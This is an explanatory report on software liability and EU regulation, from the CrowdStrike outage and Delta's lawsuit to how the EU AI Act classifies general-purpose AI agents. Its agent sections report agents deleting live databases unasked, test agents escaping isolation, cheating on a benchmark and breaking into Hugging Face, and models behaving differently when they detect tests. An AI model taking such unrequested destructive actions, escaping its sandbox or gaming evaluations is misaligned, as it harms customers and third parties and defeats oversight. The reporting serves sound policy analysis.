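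On 19 July 2024 a Falcon update crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to that February, when the company defined a new detection feature with 21 inputs but wrote code that supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every detection rule accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never read it. The July update contained a rule that required a particular value for that input. When Falcon tried to read it, it read memory past the end of the 20-item list, and Windows crashed.

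Falcon loads early when a computer starts, so many machines crashed again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but customers had to repair many computers by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices.

Simple precautions would have caught the error. All 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases accepted any value for the 21st input, and its validation software checked files as if 21 inputs would arrive. Staff had stress-tested the first rule of the new type but not the later ones, and they released the July file without first trying it on a small group of customers. The company added the missing memory check six days after the outage. It also introduced staged releases, and customers can now choose when and where to install these files.

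Microsoft's certification programme tests each new version of CrowdStrike's Falcon software for Windows, using the latest rule files available at the time. But CrowdStrike treated the files it sent between versions as configuration data, not code, and they reached customers without a new certification, even though they could make the software crash.

### Delta's lawsuit and the cost to CrowdStrike

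Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the crash cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4bn in direct losses. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Gizmodo reported that the airline lost $550m in missed revenue and extra costs but saved $50m on fuel.

According to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, Delta had to reset 40,000 servers manually and took five days to restore services, while American and United were almost back to normal within three. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta for running ageing systems and refusing help. If they are right, Delta alone could have prevented part of the loss, which is the best argument for a cap on liability.

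Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. Their 2022 contract caps liability and excludes indirect losses. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects the cap to limit any award to single-digit millions of dollars, less than 2% of the $500m Delta says it lost.

To recover more, Delta needs a claim that the contract does not control. One such claim is gross negligence. Georgia courts define it as a lack of even slight care and generally do not let a contract excuse it. Delta argues that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. Another possible claim is computer trespass, since Delta says it had opted out of automatic updates and CrowdStrike installed the file anyway. TechRadar's *Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike to go ahead after okay from Judge* reports that Delta based its case on duties outside the contract, including those under trespass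 law and cybersecurity standards, to avoid the economic loss rule.

In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let both claims proceed but rejected much of the fraud case. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that the airline could pursue much of its lawsuit, whereas Transportation Today described the ruling as favouring CrowdStrike overall. The disagreement is mostly about how much money Delta can recover. Delta can still argue that CrowdStrike was reckless with its update, but its fraud case, now much reduced, was central to its attempt to recover more than the contract allows.

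Ellerbe was also not persuaded by Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule. She wrote that both companies were sophisticated and could have written their contract to avoid the rule. She did not decide whether CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent, because a Georgia judge can dismiss a claim at this stage only if it is certain to fail. In June 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, according to CrowdStrike.

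People who had no contract with CrowdStrike have done worse in court. Passengers whose flights were delayed or cancelled sued the company for negligence and public nuisance. A federal judge dismissed their case in June 2025, holding that the law that deregulated American airlines overrides such claims, and an appeal court upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026.

Some customers may have recovered more privately. *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* (Law360) reports an insurer's claim that third parties have already fully compensated United for its outage losses. The insurer has an interest in making this claim because it is trying to avoid paying United.

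CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual report, records $60.1m of outage expenses in the year to January 2025 and $117.7m in the following year. Another $18.1m from February to April 2026 brings the total to about $196m after insurance. That is less than 4% of Parametrix's loss estimate, and it includes CrowdStrike's own legal and professional fees. It leaves out the cost of the special terms CrowdStrike gave customers to keep them.

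Investors punished CrowdStrike faster than the courts did, and its shares lost more than a third of their value within about two weeks. But its revenue in early 2026 was 26% higher than a year before, and Delta was still using Falcon when Ellerbe ruled. CrowdStrike could have paid far more than it has. The main obstacles to making it pay more have so far been contracts and legal doctrine, rather than the problem Shavell worried about, which was firms too poor to pay for the harm they cause.

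### What American authorities can do afterwards

After more than 3,000 passenger complaints, the US Department of Transportation investigated Delta over the outage. The department had authority over how an airline treats its passengers but not over how a software company tests its updates. It has since closed the case, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the widest powers over software companies of any federal agency. It enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A company deceives customers if, for example, it advertises encryption that it doesn't use. Even when a company has promised nothing, weak security can be unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs.

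The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence under this ban. It usually negotiates an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5bn in 2019 for violating a 2012 order. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws and can often seek penalties for a first offence. These laws also apply to AI companies, and California has sued OpenAI.

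Several authorities can act on one failure, as they did with Blackbaud, which sells fundraising software to charities. In 2020 a hacker spent about three months in its systems and copied data on millions of donors. Blackbaud told its customers that the hacker had not taken bank details or social security numbers. Its staff soon learned that this was wrong, but the company's next quarterly report still described such a theft as only a possibility.

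| Authority | Complaint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), 2023 | Misleading investors | $3m penalty |
| 49 states and the District of Columbia, 2023 | Poor security and a slow, inaccurate response | $49.5m settlement |
| FTC, 2024 | Poor security, and keeping data too long | Order to delete data and improve security, no fine |
| California, 2024 | Poor security and misleading statements | $6.75m settlement |

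These penalties came three to four years after the breach and depended on the theft of personal data. Every state requires companies to notify people when someone gains access to sensitive details such as Social Security numbers, and some set a deadline of 30 days. A crash that exposes no personal data does not trigger these laws, even if it stops an airline for five days.

Securities law covers a wider range of failures, but only at companies that sell shares to the public, and it protects investors rather than customers. Since December 2023 the SEC has required these companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Shareholders can also sue if a company misled them. CrowdStrike's shareholders sued, but a court dismissed their case in January 2026 and they did not appeal. The Justice Department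 and the SEC have asked the company for information about the outage and how it reports revenue.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU has decided to regulate software security before sale. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. The maker must assess the security risks, release the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. It must also keep a technical file and put the CE mark on the product, as makers of washing machines do.

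The act places products in classes according to how much damage a security failure could do.

| Class | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Games, photo editors | The maker |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers, antivirus software, operating systems | The maker, if it fully applies recognised standards or holds a suitable EU certificate; otherwise an outside body |
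| Important, class II | Firewalls, systems that detect or block intrusions | An outside body |
| Critical | Smart cards, smart meter gateways | An EU certification scheme if the Commission requires one; otherwise an outside body |

Makers can assess ordinary products themselves, and the European Commission expects about 90% of products to be ordinary. Makers of important open-source software can also assess it themselves if they publish the technical file.

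A class I maker, such as a browser company, will need an outside assessor if it has no recognised standard or certificate to use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) counts 17 standards for particular product types that ETSI, a European standards body, is developing under the act. If the standards are not ready in time, the demand for assessors could create the kind of queue that medical device makers have faced.

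The act mostly applies from 11 December 2027, but its reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. If a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, it must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. A final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix is available, and one on an incident is due a month after the fuller notice. The reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The duty also covers products that were on sale before the act.

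In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would let companies file incident reports under several EU laws through a single portal. The proposal would not change the December 2027 date.

The act probably would not have stopped the CrowdStrike update. Falcon is both antivirus software and an intrusion detection system, so its class would depend on which the law treated as its core function. An outside assessor examining the company's release process might have asked why it did not send new files to a small group first. But the act requires a fresh assessment only after a substantial modification, and a routine file of detection rules would probably not count as one. If a maker breaks the main security requirements, authorities can order a recall or fine it up to €15m or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

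The act largely excludes software that customers use only through the internet, but it covers a maker's cloud service if an installed product needs that service to perform one of its functions. A company that sells an AI agent as a program on the customer's machines, with the model running in the cloud, could therefore have to meet the requirements for both the program and the cloud service.

### The new Product Liability Directive

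The EU is also changing who pays when software causes harm. Lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product under the EU's 1985 rules on defective products. The revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states must have national laws in place by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover products that go on sale after that date.

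Liability is strict, but the victim still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. A maker can also be liable for a defect introduced by a later update, or for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe.

To prove that complex software was defective, a victim may need code and test results that only the maker has. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence if the victim presents a plausible case. The court must presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses, or if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, so a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could help a victim win. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that the product was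 likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The maker can rebut each of these presumptions.

Only people, not companies, can use these advantages, and only for certain kinds of harm. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property unless the owner used it exclusively for work. It also covers data, but not data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also used it privately. Victims can recover financial losses that result from any of this harm, but not purely financial losses.

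Suppose a freelance translator buys a program that overheats and destroys a laptop used for both work and family life. None of the files on it were backed up.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Burns to the translator's hand | Yes |
| The laptop | Yes, because it was not only for work |
| Family photographs | Yes |
| Translations for clients | No |
| Income lost while replacing the laptop | Yes, because it results from the loss of the laptop |

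If an AI agent deleted a company's customer database, the company would have no claim under the directive. A company cannot claim as a victim, the directive does not cover professional data, and the lost sales do not result from any harm that it does cover. The company would have to rely on its contract or on ordinary national law, and the directive does not stop the seller from capping its liability there. Delta would also have had no claim under the directive for its losses.

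If an agent's error shut down a hospital's systems and the shutdown injured a patient, the patient could bring a claim against the agent's maker. The maker could not use its contract with the hospital to limit that claim.

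## AI agents inside customer systems: how they work and fail

An AI model only produces text. It can write a command that deletes a database, but nothing happens until another program runs it. An AI agent combines a model with software that repeatedly runs the model's commands and sends back the results until the job is finished. To count as an agent in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a product had to make at least three tool calls without help, choose its own tools, change things on a computer and work from a loosely worded goal.

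They chose 30 prominent general-purpose products that passed. Twelve were chat assistants, five worked mainly through a web browser or a device's screen, and 13 were business platforms where customers set up their own agents.

### From an instruction to a change in a live system

An agent's main parts are the model, the surrounding software, the tools, and the credentials that let it into other systems. A credential may be a password or a token, which is a string of characters that a computer accepts as proof of permission.

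Suppose an employee of an online shop types "the test site won't load, please fix it".

1. The surrounding software sends the model this request, the seller's standing instructions and a list of available tools.
2. The model replies with a request to read the error log. The software checks whether its settings allow this without asking the employee, then runs the command.
3. The software adds the log to the text and sends everything back to the model, which writes its next request. This loop may repeat dozens of times.
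4. The log suggests that the test site's storage is damaged. The model writes a command to delete the storage and create a fresh copy, and the software sends it to the shop's cloud provider with a token.
5. The provider's system checks that the token permits the deletion, and carries it out. If the command contains the identifier of the live shop's storage, the shop goes offline.

In April 2026, PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, had a 30-hour outage. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, said that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and backups with a single command, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

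Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the cloud provider Railway's explanation of how an AI agent deleted a user's database. Nobody had told the agent to do this. It was working on an unrelated problem when it found a token on the user's computer that gave access to everything in the user's Railway account. Customers who deleted storage through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but the older route that the agent used deleted it at once. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to that route.

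### Who controls each part

Four companies controlled parts of the system that failed at PocketOS, and each could have prevented the loss or limited it.

| Part | Who controlled it | A precaution that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Anthropic, the developer | Training the model to stop before a deletion that nobody requested |
| Surrounding software | Cursor, the agent seller | Requiring a person to approve every deletion |
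| Credentials | PocketOS, the deployer, using the options Railway offered | Using a token limited to the test system |
| Tool that deleted the data | Railway, the tool provider | Delaying the final deletion |

The division of control differs between products. OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent, which works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. HubSpot, which sells business software, provides templates for its Breeze agents and runs them on OpenAI's models. Its customers fill in the instructions and decide which actions need approval. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot cannot anticipate every use and that its customers cannot inspect the model. No agent seller has much control over outside tools.

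When an AI agent fails inside a customer's system, it is harder to hold anyone liable because each company involved can point to a precaution that another company left out. The customer may have left one out too.

### Failures at customers

In July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a tech entrepreneur trying out the product. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Code deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the data, restored it within 24 hours of the founder paying for faster support.

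Amazon's own case is more disputed. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the Financial Times cited four unnamed people in reporting that Amazon's coding agent Kiro was involved in a 13-hour AWS interruption in mid-December 2025. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes the report as saying that Kiro chose to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on.

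Amazon replied that the cause was user error, because someone had set up a role with the wrong permissions. It said any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers asked about it. Amazon also said that a second incident in the newspaper's report never affected AWS. The company now requires a second person to review access to live systems.

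Amazon explains why the deletion was possible, but not why Kiro would have attempted it. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but might have seen that this was a drastic fix. Amazon gives far more detail about the size of the outage than its critics do. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) calls it a "regional outage", which suggests far wider disruption than the loss of one cost-tracking service.

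In all these cases the agent harmed the organisation using it. The cases became public because a founder posted about them or somebody talked to a reporter, so they can't show how often agents fail.

### Failures during developers' own tests

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during tests of how well they could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tests ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products have, and most of the activity came from a research model that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they exchanged messages through a shared system, reached the internet and searched other companies' computers for the answers to the test.

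The test was part of the problem. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating. But they had read online that the marking would also check their method, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to pass that check.

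The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to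 examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026), so it doesn't cover the earlier warnings. California sued OpenAI over the incident in November (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

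- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on a public software registry. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.
- A research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

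The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the attacks.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models' alignment. It largely reversed that view in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record with added evidence that the internet was real. The model kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

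Anthropic also reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, not included in these figures, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

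In October Anthropic disclosed less severe cases. Its models had exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms they should not have, and bypassed limits on access to public data, sometimes on government websites. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide, according to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026). *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that some cases came from Anthropic's internal use rather than from tests. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

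The break-ins are limited evidence about customers' agents because the developers had told the models to attack something and had removed safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents, and that the filters on Claude Code's unattended mode would have blocked two of them. But released products deleted the databases at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. In both settings, agents took harmful steps that nobody had asked for, because those steps seemed to help finish the task.

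The victims of the break-ins had no contract with the developer and, unlike the customers, had not chosen to use an agent. A check before sale would also have come too late to protect them, because the break-ins happened while the developers were still testing.

### How agents differ from the four older products

Medical device makers state what a device is for, and building owners need a certificate for a particular use, but customers can use a general-purpose agent for almost anything they can describe. Spreadsheets are also open-ended, but an agent can take actions its user didn't specify, such as deleting a file after an error.

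The damage an agent can do depends heavily on the permissions its user grants. An agent with read-only access to one folder cannot delete anything, but the same agent with an account-wide token can shut down a business. A restaurant inspector can look at the kitchen, whereas an agent's developer cannot know in advance which customers will be careless with permissions.

Agents can also change after the sale without the customer installing anything, because the model usually runs on someone else's servers. An agent that passed a customer's tests may be running on a new model a month later. Staufer and colleagues found that nine of the 30 products let customers choose between models from different developers.

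Agents often act too fast for a person to step in. At least two of the products gave users no practical way to intervene once a task had started, and four that could run unattended had no documented way to stop them. Even stopping an agent may not be enough. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that an agent that places orders or makes payments may have no safe state to return to. A company also can't recall a customer list that its agent has emailed to a stranger the way a food company can recall meat that is still in shops.

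Finally, one fault can affect many customers at once. Nearly all the products rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, so a flaw in one of these could reach the customers of a dozen sellers. CrowdStrike's faulty update spread in a similar way, but it affected every computer it crashed in much the same way. A flaw in a model might do nothing at most companies and destroy data at those that had granted wide permissions. An advantage of shared models is that regulators would have only a few to study.

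### How many tests would be enough

A developer might try to prove that an agent is safe by running it many times and counting the failures. If the agent fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For example, after 300 clean trials the developer can say only that the failure rate is probably below 1%.

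To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, the developer needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 4.7 million in total.

If customers' agents carry out ten million actions a day, a failure rate of one in a million actions produces about ten failures daily. The risk also accumulates within a task, so at that rate an agent that takes 50 actions to finish a job would fail in about one job in 20,000. Most failures will be minor, so a useful test has to define which ones count.

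| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Expected failures a day at that rate, with ten million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 10 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 0.1 |

Aviation has far stricter targets. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) notes that a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Proving that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one aircraft. Aviation authorities therefore also require a traceable record of how engineers specified, wrote and checked the software. Developers cannot produce an equivalent record for a large AI model, because its behaviour comes from training rather than from code written line by line.

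A developer may be able to afford three million trials. They would cost $3m if each cost $1, although the developer might have to repeat them for every new model. Making the trials resemble what customers do is much harder.

Suppose one action in 1,000 takes place on a computer where somebody has left a powerful token, and the agent misuses the token in 1% of those cases. The true failure rate is then one in 100,000. If the test computers never contain a stray token, the agent could pass all three million trials, and the developer would report a failure rate below one in a million. The failure rate for customers would be ten times that limit.

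Anthropic's tests had a gap of this kind. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, and its pre-release checks gave no warning of how badly Mythos 5 would behave. It has since added such a test, but says that building evaluations that reflect how a model behaves in real use is an open research problem.

Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's reasons for not publishing full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model's output often included comments that the scenarios looked like tests. The scenarios were also all variations on three situations, so the number of runs overstated the number of independent trials.

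Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes to the format of harmful requests made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. Attackers can search for wording that works and, for example, hide it in a web page that an agent will read. A failure rate measured on ordinary requests is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will handle requests written to make it fail.

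Levy and Perl want a public authority to set an acceptable failure rate and a range of inputs. Statistical tests would then show whether a system meets that rate. They found that neither the EU AI Act nor the main American risk framework specifies an acceptable failure rate. They tried their method on an automatic braking system, which performs a single task. An authority would struggle to define the range of inputs for an agent that can do almost any office work. The method also does not measure resistance to deliberate attacks.

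### What developers disclose

Customers and regulators who can't run millions of trials have to rely largely on what developers publish. The latest edition of the AI Agent Index, from 2025, covers information that was public by the end of that year. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of the 30 products and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries.

| What they looked for | Products |
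|---|---|
| Safety report on the agent itself, not only its model | 4 |
| No published results from the company's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
| Published results on how capable the agent is | 9 |

The four products with their own safety reports were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight categories. A safety report that covers only the model leaves out the tools and permissions that determined what happened at PocketOS.

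Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and companies may do safety work that they keep private or share only with large customers. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The figures also predate the incident reports of 2026, in which OpenAI and Anthropic published far more about their agents' failures than before.

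The business platforms had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety entries blank, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Many publish security certificates instead, such as SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects data. A company can pass that audit without anyone checking whether its agent might make harmful mistakes, such as deleting the wrong database.

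## How the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose agents

Most of the 30 companies' products in the AI Agent Index came without published safety tests, which no law required. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require some developers to produce such evidence and keep it ready for inspectors. The Act covers any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But its strictest duties depend on what a system is intended to do, and general-purpose agents are intended for almost any task.

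The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, and requires providers of chatbots and some other systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI. It sets no specific requirements for most AI, such as spam filters. A separate set of rules covers the general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, that agents run on.

### Product safety law applied to software

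The rules for high-risk systems use the same method as the EU's rules for products such as washing machines. The law sets broad requirements, such as appropriate accuracy, and private standards bodies turn them into technical detail. A developer that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to have met the matching requirement. Before selling the system, the developer completes a conformity assessment, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. National market surveillance authorities can inspect the system afterwards and order the developer to fix or withdraw it.

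The weak point so far is that the standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the European Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management (how a company organises its work), appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Until they are finished, a developer must decide for itself what "appropriately accurate" means for an agent, and an inspector may disagree.

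Most developers of high-risk systems will assess their own systems. The Act lists eight sensitive areas, including employment, education and critical infrastructure, and biometrics is the only one where an outside body may have to do the assessment. A face recognition company can still assess its own system if it fully applies recognised standards, but these don't exist yet. AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, follows that product's own procedure, which often involves an outside certifier.

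The developer of an agent that protects an electricity grid can assess its own compliance with the AI Act, while the maker of an ordinary firewall will need an outside assessor under the Cyber Resilience Act.

### What counts as an agent's purpose

Suppose a company sells an agent that can browse the web, run code and read documents. The agent's risk class depends on the purpose the company states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, as with American medical devices. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) explains how this works for a product with many purposes.

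If the seller presents the agent as useful for nearly everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as part of the agent's purpose. The agent is then high-risk, particularly if it could feasibly do such work and the seller could have foreseen it. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the seller's examples or marketing promote them. For example, a seller that bans use in recruitment but shows the agent sorting CVs in a product video would still be selling a high-risk system.

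The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but inspectors are likely to start from them. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

### Repairing a retailer's code

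A retailer might use the agent to fix its online shop. Software repair is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the high-risk rules do not apply to an agent sold only for coding, even if it holds a token that could delete the retailer's whole database. The list concerns threats to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a shop that goes offline for a day usually threatens none of them.

Under the draft's wording, an agent sold for every purpose would be high-risk because of what else it could do, even if a customer only wants it to write code. Sellers can avoid this by clearly excluding the listed high-risk uses in all their materials, and many probably will, because that costs less than compliance.

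The result would be much the same at a cloud company, whose failures can affect thousands of other businesses. In the draft, the European Commission classes an AI fire alarm controller in a cloud data centre as high-risk, but not AI that predicts network load or manages fault reports, because a safety component has to protect people or physical property directly. An agent like Amazon's Kiro, working on a cloud provider's software, would therefore probably not count as high-risk, no matter how long an outage it caused.

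### Ranking job applicants

The retailer next asks the agent to rank applicants for a warehouse job. Recruitment is on the list, and under the draft guidelines the agent is covered if its scores or shortlists appreciably influence the decision, even if it doesn't make the final choice. The agent is still high-risk if a manager approves each decision, because human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems, not an exemption.

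The Act exempts a listed system whose only role is to perform a narrow procedural task, prepare for someone else's assessment, improve work that a person has finished, or spot departures from past decisions without replacing human judgement. The developer decides whether the system qualifies, records the reasons and registers it in an EU database. But a system that profiles people, by evaluating personal aspects such as their likely performance at work, is never exempt, and ranking job applicants from their CVs will nearly always be profiling.

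The draft also closes the loophole of splitting the job between several agents, so that one extracts skills from CVs, another compares them with the vacancy and a third sorts the results. Each agent might look harmless alone, but the Commission would assess them as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A component stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the decision. An agent that books interviews with candidates a manager has already chosen might qualify.

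A small difference in what an agent does can determine whether it is high-risk. In the draft's example, an agent that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of skills is exempt. If the agent chooses the required skills itself, it is high-risk because it influences who can get the job.

If the seller has properly excluded recruitment but the retailer uses the agent for it anyway, the retailer has changed the agent's purpose, so it legally becomes the provider and takes on the developer's duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July and specified what the original seller then owes the new provider: technical documents, information on the known ways the system fails, and access for testing. But the seller owes none of this if it clearly said that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.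 A small retailer could therefore be responsible for proving the safety of an agent whose model it cannot inspect. Enforcing the rules against thousands of such customers would also be much harder than enforcing them against a few sellers.

### Protecting an electricity grid

An agent used in a power grid is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the national government has formally identified the operator as critical. Governments may keep that status confidential, so the seller might not know it. The draft suggests that operators can demand a compliant product when they buy one.

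An agent that can shut down part of the grid to stop equipment overheating is clearly a safety component, while one that only forecasts demand is not. The draft's examples are hard to apply to agents between these two. It classes software that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions about load, stability or shutdowns. But it also lists some anomaly detection as not high-risk, including a system that warns the control room of a coming outage, because a person decides what to do and other safeguards exist. An operator that relies on such warnings every day may find the distinction artificial.

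In its draft guidelines, the Commission also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances, although it accepts that the system's errors could disturb the electricity supply. This is hard to reconcile with the Omnibus, under which a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if its purpose is only to improve efficiency. An agent that adjusts the grid to save money could meet that test. The final guidelines will need to address this apparent inconsistency.

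### What developers and deployers must do

The job-ranking agent shows how the Act divides the work. "Developer" here means whoever legally counts as the provider, which may be the retailer.

| Duty | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce risks before sale and throughout the agent's life | Follow the instructions and monitor how the agent performs |
| Logs | Build the agent to record events automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
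| Human oversight | Let a person understand, override and stop the agent | Assign trained people with the authority to do this |
| Information | Explain the agent's accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks | Tell applicants and affected workers about its use |
| Serious incidents | Report to the authority, normally within 15 days | Tell the developer immediately, then the authorities |

The developer must also control the quality of its training and test data, protect the agent against attack, and keep a technical file that an inspector could use to check its claims. It must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone dies and 2 days if critical infrastructure is seriously and irreversibly disrupted. For an agent that ranks applicants, illegal discrimination against them would count as a serious incident.

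Unlike the rules for ordinary software, the EU AI Act calls for a file describing how a high-risk agent was tested. CrowdStrike's customers learned how the company tested its updates only after the crash. A developer of a high-risk agent would have had to document its testing before selling the agent, although perhaps nobody outside the company would read the file until something went wrong.

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a Commission estimate that compliance will add €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. The FDA charges roughly that much just to review a 510(k) application. The estimate looks low for a general-purpose agent, since three million test runs would cost far more even at a few cents each.

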